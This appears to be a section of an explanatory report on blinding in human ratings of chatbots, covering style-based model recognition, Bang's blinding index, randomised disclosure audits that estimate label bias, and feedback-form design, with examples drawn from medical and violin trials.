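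Telling one chatbot from another may be harder to learn than telling a chatbot from a person, so the size of the risk on a comparison site is uncertain. The site could reduce the risk by waiting until the end of a session to reveal all the names. But visitors who left early would never find out which chatbots they had voted for, and fewer visitors might return.

### Recognising a model by its style

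Hiding a model's name does not remove the model's habits from its answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek, and trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. Shuffling the words in each answer barely reduced accuracy, which suggests that much of the signal was in word choice. Using only the first word or word fragment, accuracy was still about 50%. Models from the same family were harder to tell apart, with 59.8% accuracy across four sizes of the Qwen model, compared with 25% by chance.

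People, who don't study 50,000 labelled answers before they rate, have had very mixed results at telling AI text from human text. Loth and colleagues' participants couldn't do it reliably. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts classified therapy transcripts correctly 56% of the time, but would have scored 67% by calling every transcript AI. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, however, annotators who often used language models were right 87.6% of the time. Paid raters who read chatbot answers all day are probably more like those annotators than like the public. None of these results shows how well people can identify one chatbot among several.

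Experts may recognize a machine's work most easily when it is poor. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, compared five interpreting programs with 26 people who translated English speech into Chinese as they heard it. Two expert raters, including Ding, scored transcripts in sets of ten, five by programs and five by people. Each set was in random order, with codes in place of names.

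Ding concedes that the raters could probably identify some of the machine output anyway. This was most likely in an unscripted interview, where several programs copied the speaker's hesitations or produced nonsense. Four of the five programs took "march" in "that march has just been constant" for the month, a mistake that no human interpreter made. The raters also saw a speech-recognition transcript beside each Chinese version, so they could have recognized a program's work by a misheard word that carried over into the Chinese.

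If the raters were harsher on work they took to be a machine's, one of Ding's two main results would understate how well the best program did on a prepared speech, where it beat 22 of the 26 interpreters on one passage and 21 on another. The other result, that the programs did much worse in an interview than on the speech, could be exaggerated, because the programs were also easier to spot in the interview.

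Ding suggests giving raters short excerpts, or choosing raters who have never seen machine interpreting. Short excerpts contain fewer clues about whether the interpreter is a human or a machine, but they also make it harder to judge whether an interpreter followed the speaker's argument. Raters who are new to machine interpreting will start to recognize its patterns as they work.

### What disappears when every answer looks alike

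A developer could try to prevent recognition by making answers more uniform. Khan told five models to answer concisely in plain text, then removed identifying formatting and stylistic markers where possible. He acknowledges that these restrictions may affect how the models express their answers and so bias the comparison.

It makes sense to hide style from raters. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where people tried to tell AI conversations from human ones, 82.5% of their explanations mentioned style. But a classifier can still usually identify which model wrote an answer after the usual restrictions on style. When Sun, Yin and colleagues limited four smaller models to a single paragraph of at most 100 words, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0%. Banning lists, bold type and other formatting reduced it to 91.4%, and it stayed above 90% when another model rephrased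 or translated the answers. These steps would work better on human raters if people rely more on the visible features that the steps remove, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

Making answers uniform may also remove something that raters ought to judge. A recipe in numbered steps is easier to follow than the same recipe in one paragraph, so a model that numbers the steps has written a better answer. If the developer rewrites both recipes as paragraphs, raters can't see that difference. If a second model does the rewriting, it may correct a mistake or introduce one, and raters will credit or blame the original model for the change.

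A developer could instead have separate groups rate the original answers and the same answers with the formatting removed. Suppose a model wins 58% of votes with its formatting and 51% without it. Most of its lead comes from formatting, but raters may have just liked the layout, and the effect would be a label bias only if they used the layout to recognise a model they admire.

### Testing the blinding

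Developers can check their blinding by asking raters to guess which system they rated. Bang's blinding index, which dates from 2004, summarises the guesses about each system:

blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / (right + wrong + "don't know")

Suppose a study includes two models, and 400 raters each score an answer from the first. Afterwards, 200 correctly guess which model wrote it, 100 guess wrong and 100 say they don't know. The index is (200 − 100) / 400 = 0.25.

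An index of 1 means that everyone guessed right, −1 that everyone guessed wrong, and 0 that right and wrong guesses were equally common. The result of 0.25 is what we would expect from 400 raters if 100 recognised the model, 200 guessed at random and 100 said they did not know.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list two informal limits for good blinding, 0.2 and a more lenient 0.3. They advise against relying too heavily on such cutoffs. The example shows why, since its 95% interval of about 0.17 to 0.33 includes both limits.

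The table shows guesses from three trials that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed. In the first, *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023), cardiologists reviewed heart-scan assessments made by an AI system or by sonographers, who are ultrasound specialists. In the second, renowned soloists judged the tone of new and old violins. In the third, patients received real or sham acupuncture.

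| What people were guessing about | Right | Wrong | Don't know | Blinding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI heart assessments | 557 | 427 | 756 | 0.07 |
| Sonographers' heart assessments | 573 | 418 | 764 | 0.09 |
| New violins | 15 | 18 | 0 | −0.09 |
| Old violins | 18 | 13 | 5 | 0.14 |
| Real acupuncture | 42 | 0 | not an option | 1.00 |
| Sham acupuncture | 2 | 19 | not an option | −0.81 |

The acupuncture results show why each group needs its own index. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, but 19 of the 21 who had the sham also thought it was real. Most patients believed they had real acupuncture whichever they received, so the first group's guesses alone would wrongly suggest that blinding had failed completely. Similarly, if raters guess "ChatGPT" for every answer, ChatGPT's index will be 1 even though they can't tell the models apart.

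The heart trial and *Deep learning approach for screening neonatal cerebral lesions on ultrasound in China* both show that blinding can work with AI output. In the second study, senior radiologists tried to tell an AI system's diagnostic material from that of junior colleagues. They were right 407 times, wrong 378 times and unsure 734 times, which gives an overall blinding index of about 0.02. Several paragraphs from a chatbot probably give a rater more stylistic clues than a medical assessment does.

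The index also assumes only two possible sources. If raters guess at random among five models, they will be right 20% of the time and wrong 80%, which gives an index of −0.6. Asking them to choose between two named models avoids this.

People who answer "don't know" in a test of blinding can still have a hunch. In *A mixed methods approach to assess the reliability of a test*, researchers asked undecided participants in a surgical trial to guess anyway. The blinding index rose from 0.15 to 0.38 in one group and fell from 0.31 to 0.08 in the other. Each group had only 13 people, so a few guesses account for these changes, but they suggest that not every "don't know" should be counted as successful blinding.

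Asking raters to guess which model wrote a response makes them think about authorship, which may influence their later ratings. The safest time to ask is after their last rating, but by then they have had the most practice at recognising the models. In *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, researchers randomly assigned women to guess their treatment early or late. A developer could do the same with raters to find out whether recognition improves over a session, and discard any ratings made after an early guess.

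Even in medicine, few researchers test whether blinding worked. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* cites an early review that found such tests in only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials.

### Good answers can give themselves away

A high index shows that raters could tell which system they were rating, but not that this changed their ratings. In a depression trial reported in *Efficacy and target engagement of dopamine agonist pramipexole for anhedonic depression*, 26 patients on a placebo correctly guessed that they were taking one. Twelve said this was because they hadn't improved, and another eight cited both the lack of improvement and few or no side effects. These patients worked out their treatment partly from the outcome the trial was measuring.

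Raters can do the same with a good answer. Suppose they have heard that one model is excellent at legal questions, so they always guess that it wrote the better of two answers. If it does write the better answer 70% of the time, their guesses will be right 70% of the time and the index will be 0.4. This can happen even if the raters recognise nothing about the model's style and their guesses don't influence their votes.

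Comparing ratings by which model raters guessed doesn't show whether their guesses biased the ratings. If raters give higher scores to answers they attribute to a famous model, the attribution may have raised the scores, or raters may have guessed that model because the answers were good. To tell which happened, a developer has to control what raters know.

### An audit that randomises disclosure

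In a disclosure audit, all raters judge pairs from the same set of answers, in random order and on the same form. A random half see the models' names before they vote. Suppose model A wins 50% of its votes against model B when the names are hidden and 56% when they are visible. In the Bradley-Terry model with a label bias *b*, the bias is the difference in log odds:

*b* = ln(0.56 / 0.44) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.24

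The gap is equivalent to about 42 Elo points. The audit needs about 1,080 independent comparisons in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

One person's votes aren't independent, because someone who admires A's developer will tend to favour A every time. If each rater casts ten votes and any two of that rater's votes have a correlation of 0.1, the audit needs 1.9 times as many comparisons, or about 2,050 per arm. Each rater should also stay in one arm, because someone who has seen the names can use what they learned to recognise nameless answers later.

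Swapping the names would require fewer votes. If A's answers win 56% under A's name and 44% under B's, the gap doubles to 12 points, and about 270 independent comparisons per arm are enough. But the developer would have to deceive raters, and those who know the models' styles might notice the swap.

### Correcting for the bias

A developer who has estimated *b* can use it to correct votes from raters who saw the names. This is useful for old data and for products where the name is always visible. If A beat B in 60% of named votes on cooking questions, the log odds were 0.41. Subtracting the *b* of 0.24 gives a corrected win rate of 54%.

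Detecting a bias takes far fewer comparisons than measuring it precisely enough to correct for it. With 1,080 comparisons per arm, the 95% interval for *b* runs from about 0.07 to 0.41, so the corrected win rate could be anywhere from 50% to 58%. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 12,400 comparisons per arm.

The developer can also estimate the bias while training a reward model on both arms of the audit:

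P(A preferred) = sigmoid(*r*A − *r*B + *b* × *d*)

Here *d* is 1 if the rater saw the names and 0 if not. The developer can use the votes from raters who didn't see the names to separate *b* from the difference in quality. After training, the developer drops *b* and keeps the scores. With more than two models, each needs its own label effect.

This correction assumes that the name adds the same amount to every comparison. Suppose that A and B are equally good at everything, and that A's name has no effect on arithmetic questions, where raters can check the answers, but raises its win rate on medical questions to 62%. If half the questions are of each kind, A wins 56% overall, and the developer subtracts 0.24 from every comparison. A's corrected win rate is still 56% on medical questions and falls to 44% on arithmetic. A reward model trained on those votes could learn to penalise whatever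 is distinctive about A's arithmetic answers. Estimating *b* separately for each subject would help, but would require a large sample for each one.

If raters recognise a model without seeing its name, the estimate of *b* is too small. Suppose a third of the raters in the nameless arm recognise A and react as if they had seen its name. A then wins 52% there instead of 50%, the audit estimates *b* at 0.16, and the "corrected" votes keep a third of the bias. Blinding indices from that arm would let the developer detect the problem, but not work out how much to add back to the estimate.

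The estimate also goes out of date, since a successful launch or a scandal can change a model's reputation within days. The results with the degraded clip in Bangalore suggest that the estimate may not hold for pairs that differ more in quality.

### Changing the form

The case for changing who asks for a rating, or how, rests mainly on reasoning and on experiments in other settings, such as the Stanford computer lesson and surveys about drugs and drinking.

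If the question appears on a form that plainly comes from someone else, instead of in the chatbot, the rater no longer has to criticise the asker. The benefit is probably small, since most of the later same-machine experiments found a small politeness effect or none. To look independent, the form should not be on the chatbot's own page under the same logo.

The main drawback of asking for feedback outside the chat is that different people may reply. Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to answer when the chatbot asks. The developer then switches to an emailed form, which 4% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied users fill in. Measured satisfaction falls from 80% to 67%. The developer might conclude that users had been polite to the chatbot, although the whole drop came from who replied. Randomly assigning users to a method wouldn't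 remove this problem, so the developer would also have to compare response rates and follow up with some of the people who didn't reply.

An easier change is to remove first-person and emotional wording from the question. "Did this answer solve your problem?" gives the user less reason to be kind than "I really hope I helped! How did I do?" The evidence that such wording matters is weak, given the results with Tourangeau and colleagues' chattier questionnaire and Heyselaar's self-praising computer, but a plain question has no drawback. Removing warmth from the whole conversation, however, changes the product that users are rating.

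Keeping ratings private is meant to reduce social desirability bias. An employee may hesitate to give the company's own model a low score if a manager can see it. The survey experiments make it plausible that privacy would help, though most of their questions weren't about a machine. But complete anonymity would stop the developer from spotting careless raters or people who vote repeatedly. The developer could still make those checks if each rater had a random code that only an outside party could link to a name, and managers wouldn't see who gave which score. Raters must actually get the privacy they are promised, and a thumbs button that sends the whole conversation to the company gives them little.

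A developer can also hide the purpose of a comparison from raters to reduce demand characteristics. *Recommendations for Designing, Conducting, and Reporting Feeding Trials in Nutrition Research* suggests that people who don't know why researchers are comparing two diets may be less affected by expectations, even if they correctly guess which diet they are on. Similarly, raters could judge two answers without knowing that one comes from a model the developer is about to launch. Raters should still know how their data will be used, which limits how much the developer can withhold.

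Recording raters' expectations can help a developer estimate a bias, though it doesn't remove it. Before the first answer, raters say how good they expect the chatbot to be, as they did in Morabito and colleagues' experiment. The developer later checks whether those who expected more gave higher scores.

Asking raters to predict a score may change the score they give, because someone who has just predicted a 6 may give a 6 to be consistent. Asking only a random half of the raters would show whether this happens. The developer also shouldn't simply subtract the effect of expectations from the scores. A person may expect good answers because the chatbot has given them good answers for months, and the subtraction would then remove some of that real quality along with the bias.

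### When the name is part of what people are rating

Blinding suits a developer who wants raters to judge only the answer. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* lists its drawbacks in medicine: it takes effort and money, makes recruitment harder and departs from ordinary practice. Blinding is therefore more useful for testing whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions than for testing how well it works in routine care.

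In the heart trial, cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI system's assessments and 27.2% of the sonographers', according to *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*. The cardiologists could hardly tell which was which, so this is good evidence about the quality of the assessments. But doctors in a hospital would usually know that an assessment came from an AI system, and might correct it too often or too rarely. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system also needs to know whether its doctors would do this, and only a trial with the source visible can measure it.

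Reputation can also be part of what a customer is paying for. A soloist who wants the best tone should try violins without knowing which are old, but one who wants a violin that will sell tickets has good reason to ask who made it. Someone choosing a chatbot for confidential work may also care about its developer's privacy record, which individual answers don't show.

Evaluations are hard to blind when raters have used the product for a long time. Suppose a baker has used the same chatbot for a year to scale recipes and draft orders. She knows that it is reliable with quantities but unreliable with delivery dates, so she checks the dates. The chatbot is more useful to her than to a stranger, and a stranger's vote on one unlabeled answer wouldn't reflect that. If the company wants to know whether she will keep her subscription, it should ask her about the product by name.

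These arguments are weaker when ratings are used for training. A reward model's input includes the text of an answer but not the year of experience behind the baker's rating, so if she rates an answer highly out of loyalty, the model may learn to reward the chatbot's phrasing. The company can use the rating she gives when she knows the chatbot's name to decide what to sell, and train the next model on comparisons with the names hidden. It can also show her two answers from the chatbot she already uses and ask which is better. She can then use everything she knows about the product, and its name doesn't favour either answer.
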